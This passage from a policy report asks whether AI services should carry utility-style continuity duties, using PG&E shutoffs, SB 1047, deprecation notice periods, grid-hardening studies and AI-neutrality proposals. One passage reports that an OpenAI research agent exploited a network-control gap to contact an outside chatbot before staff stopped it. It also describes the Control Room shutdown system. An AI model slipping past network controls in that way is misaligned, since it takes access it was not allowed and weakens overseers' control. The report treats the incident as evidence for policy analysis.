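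ABC7 News' *California Public Utilities Commission sanctions PG&E over power outages* (2019) reports that the commission's president, Marybel Batjer, ordered changes on 14 October, including a goal of restoring power within 12 hours. A year later the commission's independent consumer advocates asked for a fine of nearly $166 million. They called the poor notice "a major public safety failure" that had endangered people who rely on dialysis machines and powered wheelchairs, according to Insurance Journal (2020).

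In May 2021 a CPUC judge set PG&E's penalty at $106 million. The commission subtracted $86 million for bill credits that PG&E's shareholders had already funded at the governor's direction, which left $20 million. Of that, about $12.2 million went to customers in the affected areas, $6.4 million to Medical Baseline customers there, and $1.4 million to a programme that supplies backup batteries.

The commission punished PG&E for carrying out the shutoffs badly but didn't forbid the company to cut power again. Under rules the commission adopted in June 2021, utilities deciding whether to cut power must weigh the risk of starting a wildfire against the harm of a shutoff, according to CPUC's *Evolution of PSPS Guidelines*.

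PG&E still failed to send 146,110 notices in five shutoffs during 2021, according to CPUC's *Resolution SED-12* (2024). About a quarter were advance warnings, and the rest should have gone out when the power went off or came back. In one shutoff the company also failed to notify 58 Medical Baseline customers. The commission found no evidence that anyone was hurt. A later CPUC resolution lists 4,272 missed notices for 2022 and 2023 together, but it covers only the violations still in dispute, and the number of notices due also depends on how often it is windy.

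These figures exist because utilities must report every shutoff on a standard form. PG&E's *Public Safety Power Shutoff Post-Event Report* (2026) is dated 2 June, ten working days after the shutoff it covers ended on 18 May. Nobody can produce similar figures for AI outages because no regulator collects them.

### The shutdown clause in SB 1047

In August 2024, California's legislature tried to require developers of very large AI models to be able to shut them down promptly. *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. It defined a "full shutdown" as stopping the model's training and every copy under the developer's control, so a hospital running its own copy of a downloaded model could have kept using it.

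The bill also addressed continuity in a single sentence, which required a developer carrying out a shutdown to "take into account, as appropriate," the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The developer had to specify in advance the conditions under which it would carry out a shutdown, and to publish its safety plan, though it could redact parts to protect trade secrets or public safety. A hospital might therefore have learned what would trigger a shutdown, but the bill gave it no right to a warning, a replacement or a review. If a developer had considered hospitals only briefly before switching off their service, the state attorney general would have had trouble proving a violation.

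Companies that rent out large computing clusters also had to be able to shut down their customers' models. The sentence about critical infrastructure did not apply to them, so a cloud company could have cut off the model behind a hospital's software without considering the hospital.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it sorted models by size and cost, regardless of whether people used them in high-risk settings. That objection is sound for shutdowns, because the harm from switching off a model depends on who is using it that day.

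A year later California enacted SB 53 (text in AGORA's database of AI legislation, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and to report certain safety incidents to the state. It has no shutdown requirement, so the sentence about critical infrastructure was dropped as well.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to addressing both sides of the problem. Its high-risk rules call for a stop procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state", and they mention backup plans as one way to make a system robust. Regulators and standards bodies will have to spell out what counts as a safe state for an emergency call centre in the middle of a call.

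### An off switch for research

The most detailed public account of an AI off switch is OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026), which describes a central system that tracks the jobs running on the company's research computers. The system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Whenever a job requests more output from a model, the software checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses the request if someone has marked the job to stop.

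On 20 September, an OpenAI research agent exploited a gap in the network controls and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the job, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

If Control Room itself breaks, the research jobs stop too. That is sensible for research, where a stoppage means losing an evening's work, but in a hospital a fault in the off switch would cause an outage. The American priority scheme for landline calls instead lets calls through when its checking system fails. If its own checks failed, an AI provider could likewise let requests through from a list of hospitals and call centres, and refuse everyone else's.

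Control Room does not run the services that customers use. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, says that, according to OpenAI, those services have a more centralised system with its own means of taking a model down and handling emergencies. The report mentions neither a time limit nor any warning to customers. Once a model is public, OpenAI relies more on the model's training, on filters that block dangerous requests, and on investigating users afterwards. This is mostly good for a hospital, because a filter or a closed account affects fewer people than a shutdown.

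### Retiring old models

Providers switch off working models all the time, and here they do give notice. Unlike an American phone company that wants to end a service, they need nobody's permission. The periods they publish differ quite a lot:

| Provider | Notice before retiring a generally available model |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months, or three for specialised versions, unless safety or legal compliance requires less |
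| Anthropic | At least 60 days |
| Microsoft's Azure | At least 60 days, under its 2025 policy |

OpenAI's *Deprecations* lets the company decide when safety requires less notice. Anthropic has shortened its notice period. In late 2024 it promised at least six months for all but its oldest models, and in 2025 it gave users of Claude Opus 3 just over six months. Anthropic now promises 60 days in its *Model deprecations*, and it is giving users of Claude Opus 4.5 exactly that, having announced on 23 November 2026 that the model would end on 22 January 2027. A hospital that uses the model has to test a replacement over Christmas, during flu season.

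The hospital may not hear about the change directly. Anthropic emails customers who use the model through its own API, so the message goes to the software company that built the hospital's tool. Customers who use the model through a cloud company have to check which date applies to them.

Providers also differ in what happens on the day they retire a model. Requests to a retired Claude model fail with an error message. Microsoft automatically moves customers on its standard deployments to a newer version, region by region. That keeps the service running, and a regulator would probably prefer it, but clinicians could start getting answers from a model their hospital has never tested, whereas with an error message they would at least know that something had changed.

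Keeping every old model available would be expensive, since Anthropic says cost and complexity rise roughly in line with the number of models it serves. It has promised to preserve the weights of the models it retires. A short freeze on withdrawals would cost much less. If a flood hit on 20 January, a withdrawal rule could require Anthropic to keep Opus 4.5 running for hospitals in the area until the emergency ended, and then for a few more weeks so they could finish testing. The freeze would tie up some computing power during a shortage, so it should cover only listed users who still rely on the old model.

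### Full stop, reduced service or handover

When a provider does have a good reason to stop, it can do so in at least three ways.

| Design | What the provider does | When it does least harm |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop | Refuses all requests at once | Wrong answers look right, or intruders control the system |
| Reduced service | Switches to a simpler or older model, or turns off the risky functions | The fault affects one model or function, and the hospital has tested the rest |
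| Handover | Warns the hospital, finishes work in progress, then stops | The danger can wait a few hours, and the hospital has a fallback |

At the hospital with 100 searches an hour, a 2 am update might make the model confuse milligrams with micrograms, a thousandfold error, in some of its answers. Pharmacists would normally catch most of these mistakes. If they were busy with flood patients and the provider couldn't tell which answers were wrong, it should switch the service off immediately, even though the hospital would lose the work of five clinicians.

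Switching the service off does not correct the answers that staff have already used. If the fault had run for two and a half hours, as long as OpenAI took to stop its research agent in September, the hospital would have about 250 answers to recheck. The provider should send the hospital the time of each answer, so that staff can start with the patients who have already had a dose.

Now suppose the provider finds that only the newest model has the fault, and that the hospital tested the previous one in the spring. With the older model, each search takes six minutes instead of five. The hospital loses 100 minutes of staff time an hour, which is less than two clinicians' work, so reduced service is clearly better than a full shutdown. The provider should tell staff on screen that the model has changed, because they may otherwise trust it too much. A provider could also turn off the written answers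 and let the tool keep finding the right pages of the chart. Neither option helps if a breach has reached the systems that all the models share.

A handover period before shutdown suits a danger that is serious but not immediate. Suppose engineers find a security flaw in the provider's systems, with no sign that anyone has used it, and need to shut the service down to fix it. The provider could give a hospital that relies on the service four hours to call in staff and save summaries for its sickest patients. If an intruder got in during the second hour, the provider would have to shut the service down at once, so the hospital should do its most urgent work first.

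A call centre that uses AI translation may need only minutes to switch to human interpreters. The software finishes the calls already under way, and new callers go to the interpreters. A 35-second cutoff like the one in OpenAI's research system would end some calls mid-sentence. A company that served centres in a dozen states would overwhelm the interpreters if it handed them all over at once, but it could move a few at a time, as utilities do when they rotate power cuts.

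A handover does little for a hospital that has never practised working without the tool. The provider therefore needs to know beforehand which customers have a tested fallback and which older models they have approved, and it needs a phone number that someone answers at 2 am. Utilities collect much the same information about hospitals and medical customers before the windy season, but PG&E's record shows that customers on the list may still not be warned.

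After any stop that affects listed users, the provider should report to a regulator within ten working days, as PG&E does. The report should cover what the company knew, whom it warned, and why a narrower measure would not have worked. The provider should also have to file the same report when it finds a serious fault and decides to keep the service running. If regulators reviewed only shutdowns, a provider could avoid scrutiny by leaving a faulty service on.

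## Do public-service duties and public ownership improve disaster performance?

People who want the law to treat a business as a utility often claim both that a public body would run the service better in a disaster than a company with shareholders, and that a legal duty to prepare improves performance whoever the owner is. Either claim could be true without the other. Florida Power & Light is a private company that follows detailed state orders about its poles and wires, while Nashville's electricity company belongs to the city and answers mainly to local officials.

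Most of the evidence comes from the American electricity industry, because its utilities have three kinds of owner. Shareholder-owned companies such as PG&E together serve about 72% of customers, according to Legal Planet's *Who Should Own Our Electric Utilities?* (2023). Cities and other public bodies own about 2,000 utilities, most of them small. Customer-owned cooperatives mainly serve rural areas.

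### Do public utilities do better in storms?

Hurricane Irene in 2011 and Superstorm Sandy in 2012 left parts of the East Coast without power for days, and many commentators wanted cities to take over the private utilities. In *Power to the People*, Boylan (2016) tested whether municipal ownership would help, using data from 1999 to 2012 on 241 investor-owned, 96 cooperative and 94 municipal utilities. He looked at how much electricity people used after a storm, since a home without power uses none.

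In Boylan's study, investor-owned utilities performed better after storms than municipal ones. After a storm that did damage equal to 1% of local personal income, households served by municipal utilities used 1.85% less electricity, while use among customers of investor-owned companies did not measurably change. These figures come from Rice University's summary of the study, *Investor-owned utilities may be better prepared to handle catastrophic weather*. If the drop lasted for the month of the storm and the month after, and power cuts caused all of it, the average home served by a municipal utility lost about 27 hours of power. Municipal utilities also spent 47% more per mile of line on maintenance. Boylan concluded that their inefficiency did more harm than the private companies' weaker incentive to maintain their lines.

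Both measures have problems. Electricity use also falls when people evacuate or lose their homes, even if the lines still work. A mile of line in a city serves more homes than a mile in the suburbs, so it probably carries more equipment and costs more to maintain under any owner. The extra 47% may therefore not be waste.

Figures from the American Public Power Association (APPA), which represents publicly owned utilities, suggest the opposite. They show how long the average customer was without power each year from 2013 to 2023. Major event days are days of exceptional disruption, usually from storms.

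| Owner | Ordinary days | Major event days |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 65 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| Investors | 136 minutes | 5.5 hours |
| Cooperative | 172 minutes | 6.9 hours |

The association has an interest in this result, but the data come from reports utilities file with the federal government. A 2018 analysis by the federal energy statistics agency, which Legal Planet cites, also found that municipal utilities had fewer and shorter outages.

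A more serious weakness is that reliability figures are missing for many utilities. Huang and Kahn (2022), in *U.S Electric Utility Adaptation to Natural Disasters Shocks and Green Power Mandates*, used the same federal data for 2013 to 2020 and found figures for only 465 public utilities, less than a quarter of the total. The rest may be more or less reliable. APPA's averages also don't account for where the storms hit.

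Huang and Kahn controlled for disasters, hot summers, customer numbers and local education levels. Public utilities still had the shortest outages, followed by investor-owned companies and then cooperatives. They call public utilities "about 120%" more reliable than cooperatives. Their equations use logarithms, so this probably means about 70% fewer minutes without power, close to the 63% gap in APPA's raw figures.

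They also found that disasters lengthened outages a little less each year, and that public utilities improved the least. They suggest that public utilities have less reason to strengthen their lines beforehand because government money will help pay for repairs. That explanation looks weak, because cooperatives also qualify for the main federal repair grants and improved the fastest. Cooperatives started with the worst record, so they had more room to improve.

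### One hurricane, two answers

Hurricane Irma cut power to more than 6.2 million customers in Florida in September 2017. Jamal and Hasan, in *A Generalized Accelerated Failure Time Model to Predict Restoration Time*, compared 58 of the state's 67 counties. They timed each county from when 20% of its customers had lost power until 80% had it back, which took 3.8 days on average and nine days in the worst counties.

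Restoration took about 0.6% longer for each additional percentage point of a county's customers served by private companies. A county served entirely by private companies would wait about 86% longer than one they did not serve at all.

An earlier study of the same hurricane by Mitsova and colleagues found the reverse, with longer waits for customers of municipal utilities and cooperatives. Jamal and Hasan think this is because the earlier team recorded wind only as a yes-or-no variable, so differences in wind strength showed up as differences between companies. Jamal and Hasan improved on this by using actual wind speeds. But they admit that the private companies' areas had stronger winds and more customers without power, and a single top wind speed for a whole county cannot fully correct for these differences. In Collier and Highlands counties, where the wait was nine days, private companies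 served about 87% of customers, and the hurricane cut off power to about 97% of all customers.

If findings about ownership from one storm in one state depend on how researchers record the wind, ownership probably affects performance much less than wind does.

### Density, poverty and borrowed crews

Ganz, Duan and Ji (2023), in *Socioeconomic vulnerability and differential impact of severe weather-induced power outages*, studied eight hurricanes, which avoids some of the problems of studying one. The storms cut power to over 15 million customers in 588 counties across nine southeastern states between 2017 and 2020. The researchers measured the time from the peak of each county's outage until fewer than 5% of customers were still without power, and controlled for the size of the outage, wind speed, flood risk, population and type of utility.

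Outages lasted longer in poorer counties. Each step of ten percentage points towards the poor end of a federal index of poverty, education, housing costs and health insurance added 6.1%, or about 170 minutes, to a county's outage. The estimate varied a lot between storms. It was clearly different from zero for only two of the eight hurricanes taken separately, and for Hurricane Isaias it was negative.

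In *Power outages leave poor communities in the dark longer*, a newspaper commentary on the study, Ji and Ganz (2024) say that the gap was not linked to any one utility, although their data covered all three kinds of owner. They suspect that the standard order of repairs explains it. Utilities usually restore critical sites such as hospitals first and large businesses next, then make the repairs that reconnect the most homes soonest. The rule is the same for every customer, but poor neighbourhoods may be farther from the hospitals and have older lines that take longer to fix.

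The same study found that densely populated counties got their power back sooner, which helps explain why the ownership studies conflict. Repairing a mile of line reconnects far more homes in a city than in the countryside. According to Huang and Kahn, cooperatives' territories are about a fifth as densely populated as those of other utilities. Cooperatives' long outages may be due more to serving rural areas than to their ownership, and public utilities look good partly because many of them serve compact towns.

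A small city's utility is also at a disadvantage because a hurricane can hit its whole network at once, whereas a company that serves half a state can send crews from undamaged areas. This might be why the municipal utilities in Boylan's study did badly after storms, although public utilities have few outages on ordinary days.

All of these comparisons are hard to adjust for storm exposure. *Spatiotemporal distribution of power outages with climate events and social vulnerability* covers 2,447 counties from 2018 to 2020. Outages of eight hours or more were common in the South, the Northeast and Appalachia, and most power cuts coincided with severe weather. Counting disasters is a crude adjustment. Huang and Kahn report that in 2020 the average customer lost 732 minutes of power in the Northeast and 283 in the Midwest, though northeastern counties had hardly more officially declared disasters.

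Utilities also borrow crews from one another after storms (mutual aid), so a company's restoration time partly reflects how fast it asked for help. In January 2026, an ice storm cut power to more than 230,000 customers of Nashville Electric Service, the city-owned utility, in an outage that lasted 12 days (Focal News, *Nashville Electric Service Overhauls Storm Response After January Ice Storm*, 2026). About 1,900 line workers, including crews from several states, repaired the network (Akers, *Hey Thanks, Electrical Lineworkers*, 2026).

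An independent review found that the utility called for outside crews too late, which left some customers without power for two to five days longer (Hall 2026, *NES ice storm review finds delayed response, tree trimming failures*). The review also found that the utility was unprepared to manage an emergency or keep customers informed (Akers 2026, *Report Says Winter Storm Fern 'Exposed Limitations' in NES Operations*). In August, a separate commission blamed the city government as well (Hall 2026, *Winter Storm Response Commission finds Metro Government failures in January ice storm*).

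The utility did not call the crews in time, even though it is publicly owned. Public ownership may have made it easier for residents to demand changes afterwards, and the utility now says it will arrange outside crews in advance. But PG&E, a private company, also had to change its practices after the 2019 shutoffs because its regulator ordered it to.

In November 2023, 70% of Maine voters rejected a plan to buy out the two private companies that distribute 97% of the state's electricity. Supporters had promised fewer outages. The evidence makes fewer outages plausible on ordinary days, but it does not show that the buyout would have helped after a hurricane or an ice storm.

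### Florida hardens its grid

Florida offers the longest test of a legal duty to prepare. After the hurricanes of 2004 and 2005, the state's utility regulator ordered the five investor-owned companies to inspect their wooden poles every eight years and replace the weak ones. It also ordered ten other steps, including trimming trees along the lines every three years, strengthening high-voltage structures and collecting data after each storm. The companies have had to file new "storm hardening" plans every three years.

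No major hurricane landed in Florida between 2005 and 2016, so the regulator had to wait to see how well the programmes worked. After Hurricane Irma, the Florida Public Service Commission's *Review of Florida's Electric Utility Hurricane Preparedness and Restoration Actions 2018* (2018) concluded that they were working, because outages were markedly shorter than in 2004 and 2005 and strengthened lines had failed less often than others. According to WGCU's *New hurricane preparedness recommendations Florida electrical systems*, Florida Power & Light restored power to most customers in a little over two days on average. The average after Hurricane Wilma in 2005 was more than five days.

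The commission evaluated its own policy using data from the companies it regulates, and it compared hurricanes that differed in strength and path. The companies also had more workers and better equipment by 2017, and they would have bought some of that equipment without an order.

Bohman (2022) made a more careful test in her Carnegie Mellon University doctoral thesis, *Investing in Power System Resilience*. She collected 15 years of the companies' reports and analysed 136 cases in which a storm had hit one company's territory, including many smaller storms. She measured the average time to restore power to a customer who had lost it, and controlled for wind, rain, storm surge and the share of the territory affected.

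Some of the required measures seemed to work. Burying another 1% of a company's lines was associated with restoration times about 5.3% shorter, and replacing another 1% of its poles with steel or concrete ones with times about 2.2% shorter. Extra tree trimming made no measurable difference, even though the companies do a lot of it. A possible reason, based on the commission's review, is that most outages came from trees and debris outside the strips of land where companies have a legal right to cut.

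Bohman calls her analysis exploratory, and it cannot compare Florida with and without the rules, because the reports begin only after the 2006 orders. The duty was also expensive. Burying another 1% of its lines, or 688 miles, would cost Florida Power & Light $405 million, about $79 per customer. In 2021 hardening cost between $79 and $219 per customer, depending on the company. Bohman thinks the costs have probably exceeded the savings on storm repairs. Florida Power & Light estimated that repair savings would cover 45% to 70% of the cost of strengthening its main overhead lines if a major storm came every three to five years. Neither comparison includes the value to customers of an extra day of power, which could be high for someone on a ventilator.

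Bohman also found the companies' reports unreliable. Companies may report storm outages separately from everyday ones, and one did so for Hurricane Dorian in 2019, although the hurricane stayed about 250 miles from the company's territory and brought no rain there. She objects that the commission collects figures on activity, such as how many poles a company inspected, instead of asking what share of its poles meet the stronger standard.

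The duty also had a gap. Electricity and telephone companies share many poles, so in 2006 the commission ordered telephone companies to inspect theirs as well. In 2011 the legislature removed the commission's power to do this, as part of a wider deregulation of telephones. After Irma, the commission listed inspections of other companies' poles among the options legislators might consider.

### Texas after the freeze

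After a freeze in February 2011 forced rolling blackouts in Texas, federal investigators recommended that power companies protect their plants against the cold, but the state at first left the decision to the companies. The state had far larger power cuts in February 2021. The federal inquiry found that about four in five of the plants that froze did so at temperatures their designs should have withstood.

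The state then enacted a law in June 2021 that requires power companies to prepare their plants for extreme weather. The state's grid operator, ERCOT, inspects the plants, and fines can reach $1 million a day. The first requirements took effect before the winter of 2021–22, and temperature standards came later.

ERCOT has since come through cold spells in December 2022, January 2024 and February 2025 without ordering power cuts, although peak demand rose from about 74,000 megawatts in 2022 to more than 80,000 in 2025. During the December 2022 cold spell, the Tennessee Valley Authority and Duke Energy, which supply much of the Southeast, both had to cut off customers. The federal government owns the Tennessee Valley Authority and shareholders own Duke, so the power cuts happened under both public and private ownership.

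The rule probably deserves some of the credit in Texas, but nobody can say how much, because other things changed too. None of these cold spells was as long and severe as the one in 2021. Texas has also added a great deal of solar power and battery storage, and ERCOT now keeps more power stations in reserve. The strongest argument for the rule is that it deals directly with the earlier failure, in which plants froze at temperatures they should have survived. Inspectors now check the plants' insulation and heaters before winter.

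### Backup power for telephones

Hurricane Katrina put more than 1,000 mobile phone sites out of service in August 2005. Many failed when their batteries ran down and nobody could deliver fuel for generators. In 2007 the FCC ordered telephone companies to have 24 hours of backup power at their exchanges and eight hours at mobile sites.

The rule never took effect. Mobile companies sued, arguing that many sites stood on rooftops too weak for heavy batteries or on land whose owners did not allow generators. A federal appeals court suspended the rule in 2008, and later that year the White House budget office rejected its reporting requirements. The FCC then dropped the rule. When Sandy struck in 2012, about a quarter of the mobile sites in the affected area failed. Eight hours of backup would not have kept all of them running, because the power was out for days in many places and floods had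 wrecked some of the equipment.

California went further after PG&E's shutoffs of October 2019, which at one point left more than 800 mobile sites without service, including over half of those in Marin County, north of San Francisco. In 2020 the state utilities commission required mobile companies to keep their networks running for 72 hours without mains power in areas with a high fire risk, and in 2021 it set a similar rule for landline companies.

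This duty is better designed, because 72 hours is enough for many shutoffs and gives crews time to bring fuel. There is little evidence so far that it works, because PG&E's shutoffs from 2021 to 2023 were much smaller than those of 2019 and did not test the rule on that scale. Batteries also cannot keep a mobile site connected when its cable has burned, which is common in fires.

### Walmart, FEMA and the Coast Guard

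Katrina also gave rise to a well-known argument that private firms do better in disasters without any duty. Walmart, the largest American retailer, had 126 stores and other sites closed at the peak and reopened most of them within about ten days. Its emergency centre had positioned generators and drinking water before the hurricane landed, and its managers were allowed to make decisions above their normal authority. The store manager in Waveland, Mississippi, used a bulldozer to break into her flooded store and give away supplies.

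The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) was slow to get food, water and buses to tens of thousands of people stranded in New Orleans. The economist Steven Horwitz argued in 2008 that Walmart succeeded because it knew its local markets and had to please its customers, and that governments should leave more of disaster relief to such firms.

In his own evidence, good local managers and supplies in the right place seem to have mattered more than who owned the organisation. He also praised the Coast Guard, a government service that rescued more than 33,000 people. Like Walmart, it let people on the spot make decisions, while FEMA waited for requests and paperwork to pass through several levels of government.

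Walmart also had an easier job because it could choose which stores to reopen, what to give away and when to stop, and nobody could demand to be served. The Coast Guard could not limit its rescues to people near good roads. FEMA's hardest cases were people in the city's Superdome stadium and convention centre, many of whom had no car or money and could not have shopped anywhere.

The slow return of supermarkets to New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina gives this reply some support. In *The Effects of hurricane katrina on food access disparities in new orleans*, Rose, Bodor and colleagues (2011) mapped the city's supermarkets before the hurricane and again in 2007 and 2009, checking directory listings on the ground. African American neighbourhoods already had worse access, and the gap widened after the storm. *The New Orleans Food System and COVID-19* reports that a year after Katrina the city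 had less than half as many supermarkets as before. Newswise's *Citywide access to supermarkets in New Orleans equivalent to pre-Hurricane Katrina level* reports that citywide access took until about 2014 to return to its earlier level, and that the gap between neighbourhoods, which was worst in 2007, was slowly shrinking by then.

This does not show that the chains avoided Black customers. The flood was deepest in several Black neighbourhoods and many residents had not come back, so a new store there would have had few shoppers. But residents who did return had to travel farther for food, and no law required any company to return.

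After Hurricane Ida in 2021, emergency food reached these areas more evenly. *Emergency food distribution efforts in New Orleans, LA after Hurricane Ida* maps 74 sites, listed by the city's emergency office over two weeks, that handed out cooked meals, groceries or military rations. Most poor and Black neighbourhoods had enough sites nearby, but the West Bank, across the Mississippi from the city centre, had several very poor areas with few sites. The map doesn't show how much food each site had or how long people queued, and Ida flooded far less of the city than Katrina had. The comparison suggests that firms free to choose whom they serve can respond very quickly, but that somebody still has to plan for the customers they leave out.

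### Lessons for AI services

The ownership studies give little reason to expect a government-run AI service to cope better than a private one in a disaster. A government might want its own AI for other reasons, such as protection against a foreign export order. But hospitals would still have to wait, as Nashville's customers did, if the service's engineers were slow to ask for spare computing power.

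The evidence on duties is more useful, and it supports specific requirements that an inspector can check. Florida's buried lines and Texas's heated power plants address a known cause of failure. For an AI provider, the equivalents might be a second data centre region that can take over hospitals' requests, a reserve of computing power, and the ability to reverse a bad update within a few minutes. Fast reversal would shorten failures like Microsoft's Copilot failure of 11 June, which came from its own update. Florida's tree trimming shows that a required activity can cost money every year and have no visible effect.

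Regulators could learn which AI rules work much faster than Florida did with its own rules, because AI services fail often. Wu's registry of outages records nearly 200 every six months. A regulator could first require half of the vendors to test that they can reverse updates, then compare their outages with the others' six months later. This would measure only everyday failures. A provider could reverse its updates perfectly and still run out of capacity in a flood, so the regulator would also need drills to test capacity.

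Success should be measured by how long listed hospitals and call centres go without service, with the regulator deciding what counts as an outage. If providers could exclude "exceptional" events on their own authority, as Florida's utilities can, the worst failures might disappear from the figures. An average across all customers would also be a poor measure, because a provider that reconnected its largest accounts first would have a good average while rural clinics waited, much as poor counties do after hurricanes.

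Mutual aid does not carry over well to AI services. Line workers from other states could repair Nashville's network because poles and wires are much the same everywhere, but an OpenAI engineer could not step in to repair Anthropic's Claude. AI companies could lend one another computing power if they had signed the contracts and tested the connection beforehand. They should also agree on what triggers a loan, such as a hurricane forecast or a set level of failed requests, so that they don't lose days deciding whether to ask.

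A duty on one company also does little if its customers can no longer use the service. Hurricane Ian hit Fort Myers, Florida, in September 2022 with winds of more than 140 miles an hour and a storm surge of over 15 feet. Bohman notes that a surprising number of utility poles were still standing along streets where the houses were gone. Similarly, an AI provider that stayed online through a storm would be no help to a hospital whose own network was under water, so the hospital's generators and its practice with paper charts need the same inspection as the provider's data centres.

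## Are AI companies enough like utilities for these duties to fit?

Florida could order its electricity companies to strengthen their poles because each company had its own territory and could add the cost to its customers' bills. AI companies have no territories or regulated prices. They compete with one another, change their products constantly and mostly choose whom to serve. Several scholars still want governments to regulate them like utilities, but their proposals deal mainly with fair access for businesses and barely cover floods or cyberattacks.

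### What the proposals cover

Law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) offer the broadest plan. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, they argue that a few firms control the chips, clouds and models that AI products run on. They want governments to set rules in advance, as they did for railways and telephones, instead of relying on antitrust lawsuits after the damage is done.

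One proposed tool would stop a company from owning businesses at two levels of the supply chain. The Hepburn Act of 1906 applied such a rule to American railways, which could no longer carry most goods from companies they partly owned. A cloud company under the same rule could not sell AI products that compete with its customers' products. Other proposed tools include equal treatment at published prices, common technical standards, and a government-run cloud that would compete with private ones.

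Narechania and Sitaraman warn that a cyberattack, a storm or one employee's mistake at a cloud company could shut down dozens of AI applications for hours or days, and that customers could not easily restart them on another company's systems. Common standards would make that move easier. But none of the tools they propose would require a provider to hold spare capacity, restore service by a deadline or serve hospitals first.

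Cohen treats the huge datasets behind AI models as infrastructure. Her remedies concern how companies collect and organise that data, so they would not keep a model running in a storm. But her point that people stop noticing their dependence on infrastructure until it breaks is still relevant. She also warns against widening access to computing power without considering the growing dependence on large, centralised facilities. A fair-access rule that led more hospitals to rely on the same few data centres would increase the number that one flood could cut off.

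Others want traditional utility regulation. Nie, Skeadas and colleagues (2025), in *Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility*, would put cloud companies under the state commissions that already regulate electricity. They cite single points of failure as one reason, but the powers they list cover price transparency, equal treatment and common standards. Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* pairs utility regulation with a public jobs programme for people who lose their jobs to AI.

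### The Windsurf dispute

The main example in the debate over fair access is a commercial dispute between Anthropic and Windsurf, whose coding tool ran on several companies' models and recommended Anthropic's Claude. In spring 2025 the press reported that OpenAI would buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. Shortly afterwards, Anthropic withdrew nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to Claude 3.5 and 3.7 with less than a week's notice, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025).

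Windsurf protested that it had always been willing to pay. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He said Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to use what it had for lasting partnerships. Anthropic also sold a competing tool, Claude Code. OpenAI never completed its purchase of Windsurf. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, and another company then bought what was left of the business.

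In *AI Neutrality*, Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) use the case to argue for a federal law that would require a company selling access to its model to treat similar customers alike in price, speed, reliability and uptime. The company could not favour its own products or investments, or put its affiliates first when computing power ran short. It would also have to publish its policies on refusing service and on priority, so a hospital would at least know what priority it had.

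In *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* (2026), given to a Senate subcommittee on 30 July 2026, Ramzanali traces equal treatment from the telegraph onwards. Connecticut extended its telegraph law to telephones in 1879 by adding the words "or telephone". He also quotes the 1846 telegraph rule, which included an emergency exception, but he doesn't ask for such an exception for AI. He says AI can identify a 911 caller's language in seconds, where a call centre may need minutes. His closest proposal to a crisis duty would require telephone companies to strengthen their defences against hackers.

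Windsurf's immediate problem was the short notice. Anthropic now promises 60 days' notice before it retires a model, which would have given Windsurf time to test substitutes. Windsurf did offer its users a Google model at a discount. Equal treatment is harder to apply, because a customer that a rival is about to buy may not be "similar" to the others. Ramzanali and Rajan think their rule would still have stopped Anthropic.

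A neutrality rule would benefit hospitals mostly through their suppliers, because hospitals don't compete with AI companies. If a model provider launched its own tool for searching patient records, the rule would stop it from slowing down a supplier's competing tool that a hospital already used.

The sample bill has two gaps that would matter in a crisis. It lets providers respond to security incidents as they need to, so it would not guarantee service during a cyberattack. It also bans "undue or unreasonable preference" for any class of customer, but does not give providers the legal protection that American phone companies have when they put emergency users first.

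Besanson and Celani (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, propose a narrower rule called Neutral Inference. Inference is the work a trained model does to answer requests. The rule would apply to a company only if other products relied on its model and could not easily switch, the company competed with those products, and it could make their service worse without changing its prices. The company would then have to give those products the same quality of service as its own, fair terms, and records of how its models choose among outside tools.

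An auditor would send matched requests and investigate if customers' delays or refusals exceeded those of the company's own products by more than about 15% over a week. A provider that served hospitals and its own chatbot equally badly in a flood would pass this test. But a regulator could usefully adapt the method by sending requests marked as coming from a hospital during a drill and checking whether the provider answered them ahead of the rest.

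### Several companies, no single network

Unlike a home, which has one set of electricity wires, a hospital can choose among several AI models. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic, estimated that 40% of business spending on access to models in 2025 went to Anthropic, 27% to OpenAI and 21% to Google, according to Ramzanali and Rajan. Two years earlier, OpenAI had half the market. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) reports signs that models are becoming commodities, with shrinking profit margins.

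Ramzanali and Rajan answer that this may be a "serial monopoly", in which one company after another leads for a few months and exploits its lead. That is possible, but regulators have little reason to set prices when the leader changes every year or two, because a hospital that dislikes the price can switch providers.

A customer can't switch to another AI company during a flood unless it has already tested that company's model and the company has spare capacity. If spending roughly tracks computing power, a failure at the company with 40% of the market would require the others to do two-thirds more work. American law requires mobile phone companies to carry emergency calls even though they compete. Competition is therefore a weak argument against a continuity duty, though it is a good argument against price controls.

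### A product that changes every week

A kilowatt-hour does the same work today as it did a century ago, whereas AI companies update their models almost weekly (Ball 2025, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*). Ball also points out that lawmakers who based rules on model size failed to anticipate a new training method that made smaller models much more capable.

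Narechania and Sitaraman reply that the products change quickly but the industry's structure does not. They also think waiting is risky, because by the time lawmakers understand a technology, its makers may be powerful enough to block any regulation. Ball, who distrusts a central regulator, recommends writing rules for companies rather than models. That approach suits crisis duties well, because a rule that someone must answer the emergency phone, or that a listed hospital may go without service for no more than an hour, does not depend on which model the company runs.

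A list of critical AI services would go out of date much sooner than a list of utilities. Duke's record-search tool expanded from a trial to its whole health system in under a year. A legislature should therefore write the duties into law and leave the list to a regulator who reviews it every year.

### Hospitals and the unfunded duty to treat

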